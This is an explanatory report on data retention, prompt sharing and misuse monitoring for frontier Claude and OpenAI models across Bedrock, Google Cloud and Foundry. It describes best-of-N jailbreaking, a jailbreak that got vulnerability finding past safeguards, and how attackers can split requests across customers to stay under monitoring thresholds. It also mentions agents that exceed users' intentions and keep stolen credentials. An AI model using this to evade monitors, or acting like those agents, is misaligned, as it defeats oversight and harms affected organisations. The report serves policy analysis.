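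Google says it may log "customer prompts" in this process and does not mention the model's responses. If that wording is exact, the employee who investigates can see that someone asked for help with a fraud, but not whether the model provided it. Microsoft samples both prompts and responses. Google stores the logged prompts in the customer's chosen region, but customers cannot encrypt them with keys they manage, so cannot cut off access by withdrawing a key. Google may ask the customer to explain the flagged activity, and may suspend a customer that does not deal with it.

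The ordinary process probably applies to Claude, though this is not entirely clear. Google describes the process under a heading about its own models, but lists all its generative AI services as within scope. It also says that it uses the monitoring systems described on the same page to enforce Anthropic's terms. Ordinary use of a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 falls outside the stricter rules that Google applies to "Advanced AI". Google does not say that it reports the results to Anthropic, so it could enforce Anthropic's terms against a customer without Anthropic knowing.

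Google has another process for "Google Frontier Models", a category that currently contains only one version of Gemini, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment and analyse them automatically by breaking them into anonymised fragments. Customers with a Master Agreement are again exempt from human review. Google is both the developer and the platform, so no other company has a claim to the results.

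### What Anthropic learns about the same bank

Suppose three departments of the bank use Claude to summarise loan applications. One buys it through Foundry, one through the Google-managed service and one through the Anthropic-managed service. None uses a model with special retention rules.

| | Foundry, either hosting option | Google managed | Anthropic managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Anthropic processes them | Anthropic has no access | Anthropic processes them |
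| Volume of use | Anthropic can count it, and Microsoft reports it | Google reported it under the 2024 terms; current terms do not say | Anthropic can count it |
| Contact details | Microsoft shares them, according to its April 2026 page | No published commitment to share them | No published commitment to share them |
| Safety signals | Anthropic produces its own | Google does not say whether it passes them on | Anthropic produces its own |

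Anthropic knows most about the Foundry department. It could find out that the work concerns loans, at least while it processes the requests, and it has a contact at the bank. But a data processor has to follow the customer's instructions, so having technical access to the content does not by itself allow Anthropic to study it for its own purposes. If the department has zero data retention, Anthropic could sort requests by subject only as they came in, because it could not go back to them later.

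Anthropic may know little more about the Google-managed department than how many tokens it used. Anthropic is in a similar position on Bedrock, though AWS does publish the questions on the use-case form. OpenAI's position with Azure Direct Models is even harder to describe, because Microsoft keeps the content from OpenAI and has not published what else it passes on.

These differences could distort statistics about how people use Claude. If the bank moved its Google-managed department to the Anthropic-managed service, a breakdown of tasks based on the traffic that Anthropic processes would show a rise in loan work, even though the employees were still summarising the same applications with the same model. Anthropic could correct for this only if it knew that the department had used Claude before the move, and for which tasks.

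## Claude Fable 5: a developer demands to see cloud traffic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required every customer's prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform, including those where Anthropic had told customers it had no access to their content. On Bedrock, customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their content to Anthropic. AWS had dropped that arrangement by the start of September and now stores and reviews the content itself. On Google Cloud, Google's and Anthropic's documents still conflict on what Anthropic receives.

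### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released two models that day, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic classes both as "Covered Models", its term for models it considers a large enough step up in ability to create elevated risk if misused. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

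Prompts and outputs from a Covered Model are stored for at least 30 days. They are then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them longer. Zero data retention (ZDR) is therefore not normally available. The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations that had ZDR, whether they bought from Anthropic or through a cloud company. On Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model anyway, a bank with ZDR needed a separate Azure subscription for Fable.

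The change went further on Bedrock, where AWS told customers in its launch post to turn on a setting called `provider_data_share` and warned that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS also said that Anthropic required human review as well as storage. Bedrock's web console had no control for the setting, so customers had to send a command to turn it on.

AWS (2026) gave a different impression in a shorter notice about the same launch, writing that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". This was true of every earlier Claude model on Bedrock but not of Claude Fable 5.

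Even with this permission, AWS shared content only from models that required sharing, according to the June 2026 version of its *Data retention*. If a safety classifier declined a request to Fable 5 and the customer sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, AWS did not share Opus's reply. Anthropic might then have had the declined prompt but not the answer the customer got.

### Why Anthropic wanted the traffic

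Anthropic's main argument is that some misuse is invisible in a single request. A classifier that scores requests one at a time can miss an espionage or extortion campaign, or some attempts to get around a model's safeguards, if each request looks ordinary. To find these patterns, a system has to compare many requests, so somebody has to keep them for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* presents the 30-day rule as a cautious approach for models this capable.

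Anthropic gave another reason for retention three days after the launch, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that this allowed it to "research and mitigate jailbreaks", which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It also acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

Looking for patterns across requests is a good reason to store content, but not necessarily to give it to Anthropic. AWS can also compare a customer's requests over 30 days, provided it has suitable classifiers. Anthropic would have an advantage mainly against someone who spread their activity over several platforms, since AWS cannot see traffic on Google Cloud. Jailbreak research is a stronger reason to involve the developer, because engineers repairing a safeguard need to know what got past it. How large either benefit is remains hard to judge,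 since Anthropic gives no figures in these documents for the misuse it has found in stored traffic.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in controlled circumstances, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records what they open. These limits should reassure customers worried about curious employees, but they do not help customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to hold the data at all.

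### What customers and security specialists objected to

The day after the launch, the security research firm Securosis (2026) wrote of Bedrock that "the neutrality is gone". It argued that without the separation between customers and developers, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

The complaint was partly about procurement. A bank that had approved Bedrock could reasonably have assumed that every model on it had the same confidentiality terms. After Fable 5, the bank had to check each model's terms.

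Securosis overstated the damage somewhat, because the terms for older Claude models did not change and Bedrock refused Fable requests from customers who had not opted in. But Anthropic said the policy would also cover future models of similar ability. A customer could avoid the policy for a time by staying with Opus 4.8, but would fall further behind.

If AWS sent a US hospital's patient records to Anthropic, the hospital would presumably need an agreement that covered Anthropic as well as AWS, or would have to keep patient data out of Fable. Even for its own customers with health data agreements, Anthropic publishes separate guidance on which configurations can use Covered Models. In an advisory, JetStream Security warned people in medicine, law, finance and government to learn about the new policy before giving either model another sensitive document.

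InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic would become a new sub-processor for European customers, meaning a company that a data processor brings in to handle personal data. Customers might have to amend contracts and establish a legal basis for the sharing. One German practitioner called the requirement a "deal breaker". Even a bank that trusts Anthropic's security may also need to change its agreements with its own clients.

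InfoQ also raised the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. This seems a weaker objection to the new policy, because AWS is also a US company and its customers already faced that risk. Sharing the data did mean that a second company could receive a demand.

Customers also had little time to prepare. The policy took effect on the day the models went on sale, and JetStream Security said Anthropic had changed its rules "quietly but significantly". The change sent no existing traffic to Anthropic, because customers had to opt in. But one employee with the right permissions could opt in for a whole account, and a compliance department unaware of the setting would have had no reason to block it.

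### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days on sale. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

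Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, even on its own services, so it turned the models off for everyone. On Bedrock it would have had even less information, because a request from a bank's software carries the bank's credentials, which don't show the nationality of the employee who typed the question.

The directive concerned a way Amazon researchers had found to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. It was unrelated to data retention. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

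In its defence, Anthropic said publicly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that it relied on several layers of protection, including monitoring of traffic stored under the retention policy. Researchers reported the weakness in this case, and Anthropic has not said that stored traffic revealed it. But three days of use is too short to show much about the value of a 30-day record.

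The models returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services worldwide, a return that Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported.

Anthropic promised to re-enable the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", and Bedrock was back the same day. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, recorded a successful request on 1 July and found the model listed in five regions, up from two in June (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The date for Google Cloud is less clear. An undated post on its developer forum promised that Fable 5 would be "returning soon", and by late October Google's documentation listed the model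 as generally available.

### AWS takes over the review

AWS replaced the sharing requirement with a setting called `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the content and its own staff do any human review. The change was public by 1 September, the day after Anthropic designated Fable 5.1 a Covered Model. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's launch post, described the new setting and stated that Fable 5.1 did not require sharing with the developer. Classmethod, a reseller, reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* that it switched its account from `provider_data_share` to `aws_review` on 1 September. The old setting had been in place since 9 June.

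AWS changed its Service Terms at about the same time. Around 2 September, ConductAtlas recorded that AWS had removed a reference to a data processing addendum for transfers to Anthropic. Customers still had to opt in before using the models concerned.

It is less certain when AWS stopped sending content. A copy of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* from 26 July told Bedrock customers that "retained data stays in AWS". AWS may have stopped by then, before updating its own instructions. But the July copy also said that the policy "goes into effect on June 9", so some of the text was probably written before the launch. If the sentence about AWS was also written then, it contradicted AWS's instructions from the start. A customer that used Fable 5 on Bedrock in July cannot tell from these documents whether Anthropic received its prompts.

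AWS's *Data retention*, as it appeared online in late November 2026, says that AWS does not currently share customers' content with developers, even when customers leave `provider_data_share` on. AWS stores content from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS does the reviewing.

AWS is less consistent about what its staff may read. In early November, AWS limited possible human review on its abuse detection page to traffic that a classifier had flagged, but on its retention page it says that it may review content from Fable 5 "on any request". AWS does not specify on either page whether it shares its reviewers' findings with Anthropic, so Anthropic may have secured a check on misuse without learning the results.

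After talks with more than 100 enterprises, Anthropic said that many of them, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention", according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default. Eligible customers may temporarily use Fable with ZDR for internal applications until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

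### How Bedrock decides whether to accept a request

Bedrock now has four retention modes. AWS ranks them by how much the customer permits:

`none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share`

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | No storage of content and no sharing |
| `default` | Whatever storage the model normally requires, by AWS only |
| `aws_review` | Storage and human review by AWS |
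| `provider_data_share` | Formerly, sharing with the developer; now treated in the same way as `aws_review` |

Customers can set a mode for a project, which is a subdivision of an account, or for the whole account in one region. A fifth value, `inherit`, means the customer has not made a choice at that level. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value other than `inherit`.

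Each model also has an `allowed_modes` list, which contains the minimum mode the model requires and every mode above it. Bedrock accepts a request only if the effective mode is on that list. The list contains `aws_review` and `provider_data_share` for Fable 5.2, and all four modes for Opus 4.8.

For example, a bank might set its account to `none` in one region, set its fraud team's project to `aws_review`, and leave its loan team's project on `inherit`. Both teams then send the same prompt to Fable 5.2.

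| Route | Effective mode | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud project | `aws_review` | Accepted; AWS stores the content for up to 30 days and may review it | Accepted; AWS stores nothing |
| Loans project | `none`, from the account | Refused | Accepted; AWS stores nothing |
| The `bedrock-runtime` endpoint, which has no projects | `none`, from the account | Refused | Accepted; AWS stores nothing |

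The fraud team's permission does not cause AWS to store its Opus traffic, because the mode only sets the most retention the customer will allow, and what AWS retains depends on the model. AWS was less clear about this in June, when it gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose content it retained but promised on the same page that nothing had changed for older models. The page now says that AWS does not retain Opus 4.8 content in any mode.

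Bedrock would also refuse the bank's Fable requests if the bank had never chosen a mode, because the effective mode would be `default`. This probably explains a failure that Classmethod reported in July without identifying the cause. Its request from Virginia worked, but another from Tokyo failed with a message that the mode `default` was not available. AWS now explains that the setting applies only in the region where the customer made it, so Classmethod may never have chosen a mode for Tokyo.

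Administrators can prevent employees from opting in. AWS provides a sample policy that blocks every mode except `none` across an organisation, and another that permits storage but not human review. Either policy would make Fable unavailable to the bank's programmers.

Customers who opted in to `provider_data_share` in June can keep that setting and still use Fable, but AWS recommends switching to `aws_review` because the old mode grants a permission that AWS no longer uses. A cautious bank would switch, because if AWS resumed sharing under the old name, accounts that had kept the setting might already count as having agreed.

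### Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum

Google Cloud had a short contract amendment, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* (last modified on 27 May 2026), ready before the launch. Customers must accept it once for each project before using any model that Google designates as "Advanced AI". The designation covers all versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and by November Google had extended it to several families of OpenAI models.

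By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's own account for up to 60 days. Google may review them with automated tools or, where necessary, authorised staff, and may combine data for that purpose. It may do this only to ensure safe use that complies with Google's rules and the contract. A study of what banks use Claude for would not obviously qualify.

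The addendum applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions" and overrides the rest of the customer's agreement where they conflict. A large bank whose Master Agreement exempts it from Google's ordinary prompt logging would therefore lose that exemption for a project that uses Fable, but keep it for its other projects.

Google's documentation gives a storage period of 30 days. This is compatible with the contract, which sets a maximum of 60, but a customer who accepts the addendum has agreed to storage for up to 60 days. Google also promises 30 days' notice before it designates a model or feature already on general sale as Advanced AI. That would protect a bank from a sudden change to a model it already uses, but it would not have helped with Fable 5, which was new.

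The addendum does not say that Google will send content to Anthropic, but Google does so through a separate setting, which Google Cloud described in July 2026. When a customer sets `dataSharingEnabledProvider` to `ANTHROPIC`, Google shares the logged prompts and responses with Anthropic "in real time". Google explained that some developers require a tamper-proof log for their trust and safety teams.

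A bank's security settings might prevent this. Google blocks sharing by default for projects protected by VPC Service Controls, a feature that stops data from leaving a defined boundary. Customers have to file a support case to allow sharing. Administrators can also withhold the permission needed to turn it on.

### Does Anthropic still receive Fable content from Google?

In August 2026, Google told customers that they had to enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This conflicted with Anthropic's retention page, which had said since at least 26 July that "retained data stays in GCP" (Google Cloud). The conflict remained in November, when the page still contained that sentence.

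In late October, Google Cloud listed sharing data with Anthropic as one of the steps for enabling the model on its Fable 5 page. Its abuse monitoring page still included the requirement on 23 November. Google Cloud also wrote on that page that "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools to analyse logged data, whereas the August version mentioned only Google.

It is also unclear whether Google's mandatory sharing requirement applies to Fable 5.2. Anthropic lists the model as available on Google Cloud and applies the same 30-day rule to it, and Google's addendum covers all versions of Fable. But Google's sentence about mandatory sharing names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Google may have meant to include later versions.

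The disagreement may exist because Google stopped sharing the data and left old instructions online. The relevant sentence in them now begins "For Anthropic Anthropic's Claude Fable 5", which looks like the result of an automatic change of product name, so perhaps nobody has reread it recently. It may also be that Anthropic analyses the logs inside Google Cloud, in which case the data could "stay" there while Anthropic still had access. Or Anthropic's sentence may describe only the copy that Google stores, not the one it sends.

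Google's description of real-time sharing with Anthropic's safety teams fits the last explanation best, though that description dates from July. Until one of the companies corrects its documents, a bank that turns the setting on should assume that Anthropic can read its Fable prompts. The bank can check whether it has permitted sharing, but not whether sharing takes place. AWS has said that it no longer uses the equivalent permission on Bedrock, but Google has made no such statement about its own setting.

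## Monitoring for misuse without giving the developer the prompts

After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic still wanted to compare requests over time, but many of its customers could not let it keep them. Two newer systems try to satisfy both sides. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and had opened a public beta by 25 November. In both systems, software rather than the developer's employees reads a customer's stored prompts and outputs.

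OpenAI receives a short safety signal about a problem, while Anthropic's system alerts the customer. It is much less clear what Anthropic itself learns.

### Why scoring each request separately is not enough

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they might be the start of a cyberattack.

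Some attacks are hard to spot from one request. Anthropic describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The use of a stolen password or access key is another example, because the thief's requests carry the real customer's credentials.

Storing only the classifier scores would not solve this. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with older zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, to enforce its usage policy. But if both of Houze's questions score as harmless, nothing in the scores connects them, so the software has to reread the text.

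### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps a ZDR customer's content on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related requests.

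When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. If a thief used the bank's access key to plan an intrusion, OpenAI might learn that the bank's account had produced a severe alert about cyberattacks, and the bank would have to find the rest in its own records.

OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still cannot open the content. A customer who disagrees can appeal and may choose to send OpenAI the relevant material. This protects confidentiality but weakens the customer's position in a dispute. The bank could lose access because of an alert that nobody at OpenAI had been able to check, and the quickest way to show that it did nothing wrong might be to hand over the prompts it wanted to keep private.

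The rule against staff review has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review, even for ZDR customers.

OpenAI says where the content is stored, but not where the software reads it. A classifier usually needs readable text, so the content must first be decrypted on a machine that could belong to the customer or to OpenAI. A promise that staff have no copy of the keys does not rule out decryption on OpenAI's servers, because a program there could still use the keys temporarily.

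In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposed combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. With both, a bank could in principle confirm that only an approved classifier had read its prompts. These techniques might be used in Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI's announcement of it mentions neither confidential computing nor remote attestation. Tetali also listed software updates among the open problems. A bank's verification of one version of the classifier would not cover the next version.

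The announcement leaves out other details that a customer would want:

- which categories of alert exist, and how the software assigns a severity
- how long the customer must keep its content available for analysis
- whether OpenAI compares signals from different customers
- whether the system will work on Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, where the cloud company runs OpenAI's models

Microsoft was among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Microsoft may have been testing the system for its own use or for Foundry. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Until it appeared, The Next Web noted, no outsider could check the central claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

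### Following the data through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the bank buys Claude Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic and turns on EFS, Anthropic still runs the model and returns the answer. The prompt and output then go into the bank's own cloud storage, in what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), a report on the public beta, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

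The bank can encrypt the stored data with its own keys, but Anthropic's software can still read it. Under *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, Anthropic's general guide to customer-managed encryption keys, the customer writes a policy that lets Anthropic's systems encrypt and decrypt the data. Amazon's audit log then shows each time those systems call the key. The guide does not mention EFS by name, but the EFS monitor needs some similar permission to read what it analyses. The bank therefore gains a record of when the key was used, and it can withdraw access. If it did, the monitoring would presumably stop, and Anthropic might then refuse the bank's requests to Fable.

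Automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of this traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the systems look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. They can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

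If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect the case from the bank's cloud storage or through an API, and feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, so an analyst has to look up the conversation in the bank's storage to see what happened. The case must therefore contain something that identifies the conversation, but Pogorelec does not list the case's fields.

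A customer can choose any combination of customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the bank pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

Some features stop working. With the full ZDR version of EFS on Anthropic's own service, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, so a bank that summarises loan applications in overnight batches would have to send them as ordinary requests. For Fable and Anthropic's other Covered Models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed data format.

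The two-year exception for flagged content should worry a careful customer. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", which seems to include EFS. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies. The exception may be left over from the older kind of ZDR, but the bank should get written confirmation before relying on that.

### The cloud company operates the safeguards on Bedrock

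The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, praised EFS because "we keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". But on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment, according to Pogorelec. The cloud company's staff cannot review the conversations either.

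Anthropic therefore depends on AWS and Google to run a safety system it designed with them. The published descriptions do not cover who updates the classifiers or how Anthropic would find out if one stopped working.

In early November, AWS wrote that the temporary zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for Bedrock customers eligible for EFS would last through 31 December 2026. The usual 30-day storage will then apply. Customer-owned storage and keys are planned as part of the programme. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

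### What Anthropic learns, and what happens if nobody reads the case

The table shows what the companies have said about a suspicious pattern after the software finds it.

| | Private Safety Processing | EFS where Anthropic runs the model | EFS on Bedrock and Google-managed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case | A Safety Case |
| Developer receives | Category and severity | Not stated | Not stated |
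| Who reviews the content | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Who can act against the account | OpenAI, using the signal | Anthropic under its general terms, if it learns of the problem | The cloud company under its general terms |

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its retention page specifies whether Anthropic receives the number of Safety Cases, their categories or any other total, and Pogorelec does not report it. Where Anthropic operates the monitoring, it could count the cases without reading any prompts. It probably learns something, since it would be odd to run a detector without knowing how often it goes off, and Anthropic does keep classifier results under its older ZDR agreements. On Bedrock, Anthropic more likely receives no totals, because a data flow that stays entirely with AWS would, taken literally, exclude even a monthly count.

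The same documents set no deadline for reading a case and no penalty for ignoring one. Anthropic writes that flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there". If the monitor detected a thief using the bank's key to write attack software, the case could sit unread for two weeks. Anthropic could suspend the account only if it learned of the problem. Classifiers that score individual requests might still block some of the thief's work.

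AWS can suspend Bedrock customers who ignore its emailed questions about possible abuse, but it is unclear whether a file in a storage folder counts as a question. AWS operates the system that creates these cases, so it could follow up unanswered ones by email, but it has not said that it will.

The problem is harder when the customer is the one misusing the model, because an alert sent to the customer warns the culprit. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude most criminals, though perhaps not a dishonest employee with access to the alert queue. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the severity whatever the customer does.

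### Custody against a view across customers

Customers have good reasons to want custody of their data. Giving it to a new holder would require contract changes, and many regulated firms have rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own security staff are already cleared to read them.

The customer's staff may also be better reviewers. If the software flags an employee for asking Claude how to break into a banking application, the bank can quickly find out that the employee's job is to test that application for weaknesses. A reviewer at Anthropic would see only the prompts and might well misjudge the request.

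But customers have to review the alerts themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says the alert queue "is now yours to staff". Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. If the software raised one false alarm for every 50,000 requests, a bank sending a million requests a month would have 20 to clear. A large bank could manage that easily, but a small hospital with one security employee might not. Help Net Security also noted that the 100 or more companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

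The other drawback affects everyone else, because monitoring customers separately can miss an attack spread across several of them. Suppose the software opens a case after 20 suspicious requests, and an attacker who has stolen keys from ten companies sends eight such requests with each company's key. Software that counts each customer's requests separately would not open a case, but software that counts them together would find 80 and open one.

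Anthropic says detection has to correlate data "across time and accounts", but does not say whether the accounts may belong to different customers. Where Anthropic operates the monitoring, its software could in principle compare accounts without anyone reading the text. AWS could do the same for its own customers, but not for any part of a campaign that ran on Google Cloud.

Losing the view across customers matters mainly when an attacker uses many accounts. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations, but an attacker can target that many from a single Claude account, and monitoring that account alone would then reveal the whole operation. The use of many accounts is a realistic worry because Anthropic has seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials, though it has not said how many such cases involved several customers at once.

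The developer also loses material for research. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that includes specialists in threat intelligence, the study of how attackers work. The September report explained that one AI agent had delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, details that a category and a severity would not include. Anthropic will still see such details in traffic it stores for other customers, but it will see fewer of them for the banks and hospitals that choose EFS.

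OpenAI's signals still give it a limited view across customers. If ten customers produced severe cyber alerts in the same week, OpenAI could notice the cluster and ask them to share details. It would not know whether one attacker was responsible. In the example above, it would receive no signals, because no customer reached the threshold.

### The companies' replies

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether monitoring required data retention. Anthropic wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI answered that it could detect such patterns and still offer zero data retention (ZDR). The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web.

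The technical disagreement was smaller than it looked, because both systems store content for later analysis, and "zero data retention" now means that the developer does not hold that content in readable form. Anthropic argued in September that EFS keeps the safety benefit of retention while changing who has custody. This is a fair description for attacks on one customer if the window is long enough. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the window's length, so customers cannot judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape notice.

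Anthropic agrees that human review is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and says regulated customers asked for the reviewer to be one of their own employees. OpenAI responds to the same concern by saying that customers can voluntarily share content to support an investigation. Neither company's announcement addresses an attack spread thinly across many customers.

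### Could the same software count ordinary uses?

Both systems already do most of what a usage survey would require. Software reads content that the developer's staff cannot see, assigns it to a category, and passes on a result without the content. A different classifier could label a sample of requests as programming, translation or loan processing and return only the counts. The operator would add up the counts from many customers before publishing anything.

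OpenAI could publish one aggregate statistic, the rate of suspected misuse by category, without any new access, because it receives the category of every alert and must know roughly how many requests it handles. Readers would learn what the software flags, but nothing about the ordinary requests that make up nearly all traffic.

EFS would need more changes. Its results go to the customer, so Anthropic would have to add a way to get counts back, if it does not have one already. On Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud company would have to run the classifier and pass on the totals. Anthropic's retention rule covers only its most capable models, so requests to Claude Opus might never enter the storage that the software reads. Because only eligible organisations can join, the figures would describe large regulated firms far better than start-ups.

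Getting permission is a bigger obstacle than engineering. Customers accepted EFS on the understanding that only automated safety monitoring would read their conversations, and that nobody would use the data to train models or classifiers. Counting loan applications is not safety monitoring, so a developer that quietly added it would give customers a reason to distrust the whole arrangement, including the part that catches thieves. The developer would have to ask customers first, unless a law required the count.

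## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what developers disclose about usage

Developers could publish much of what they know about the use of their models without any new monitoring software, at least for the services they run themselves. Few do. The fullest record of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly university researchers has compiled since 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT.)

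Contracts with cloud platforms seem to explain only a small part of this lack of disclosure. Every company in the index's latest edition also ran its own service, and most published almost nothing about how much people used it.

That edition appeared in December 2025 and describes companies' practices in the middle of that year, well before the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented it as the current one in July 2026. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

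### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Each indicator has a question, a rule for awarding the point and an invented example of a good answer. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. The researchers scored each company on one flagship model, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic and o3 for OpenAI.

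The researchers asked 23 companies to write reports on themselves, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled the reports from public information. Microsoft was among those that declined. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A missing point therefore usually means that the company had a chance to fill the gap and didn't, or that its answer fell short of the rule. (Stanford's center has partnerships with IBM, the top scorer, and with Google. The researchers say these did not affect the results.)

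### The questions about usage

Five indicators make up the group that the researchers call "Usage Data". The last row of the table comes from a second group, "Impact".

| Indicator | Question | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels with usage data | "What are the top-5 distribution channels for which the developer has usage data?" | A list of the channels, with the measure used to rank them |
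| Amount of usage | "For each of the top-5 distribution channels, how much usage is there?" | Queries per month, to one significant figure |
| Classification of usage data | "Is a representative, anonymized dataset classifying queries into usage categories disclosed?" | A dataset that reveals categories of tasks; access may be limited to researchers |
| Data retention and deletion policy | "Is a policy for data retention and deletion disclosed?" | A policy that covers training data and how quickly deletions reach the model |
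| Geographic statistics | "are statistics of model usage across geographies disclosed?" | Country-level figures, even if incomplete or vague |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | "what portion of usage is consumer versus enterprise?" | Percentages, by number of queries or by revenue |

A distribution channel is any service through which people can query or download the model, so Bedrock counts as one for Claude. Usage data is anything the developer can use for purposes such as analytics or training, including data the channel collected and passed on. If Anthropic can analyse the usage records AWS sends it, Bedrock is a channel with usage data, even though Anthropic never sees prompts there.

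Another indicator, in the group on a model's release, requires only a list of the main channels.

The Impact group has seven indicators. Besides the split between consumers and enterprises, they cover:

- the main products that use the model, inside the company and outside it
- monthly users of the company's own products
- the largest enterprise customers and government contracts
- a measured benefit of using the model.

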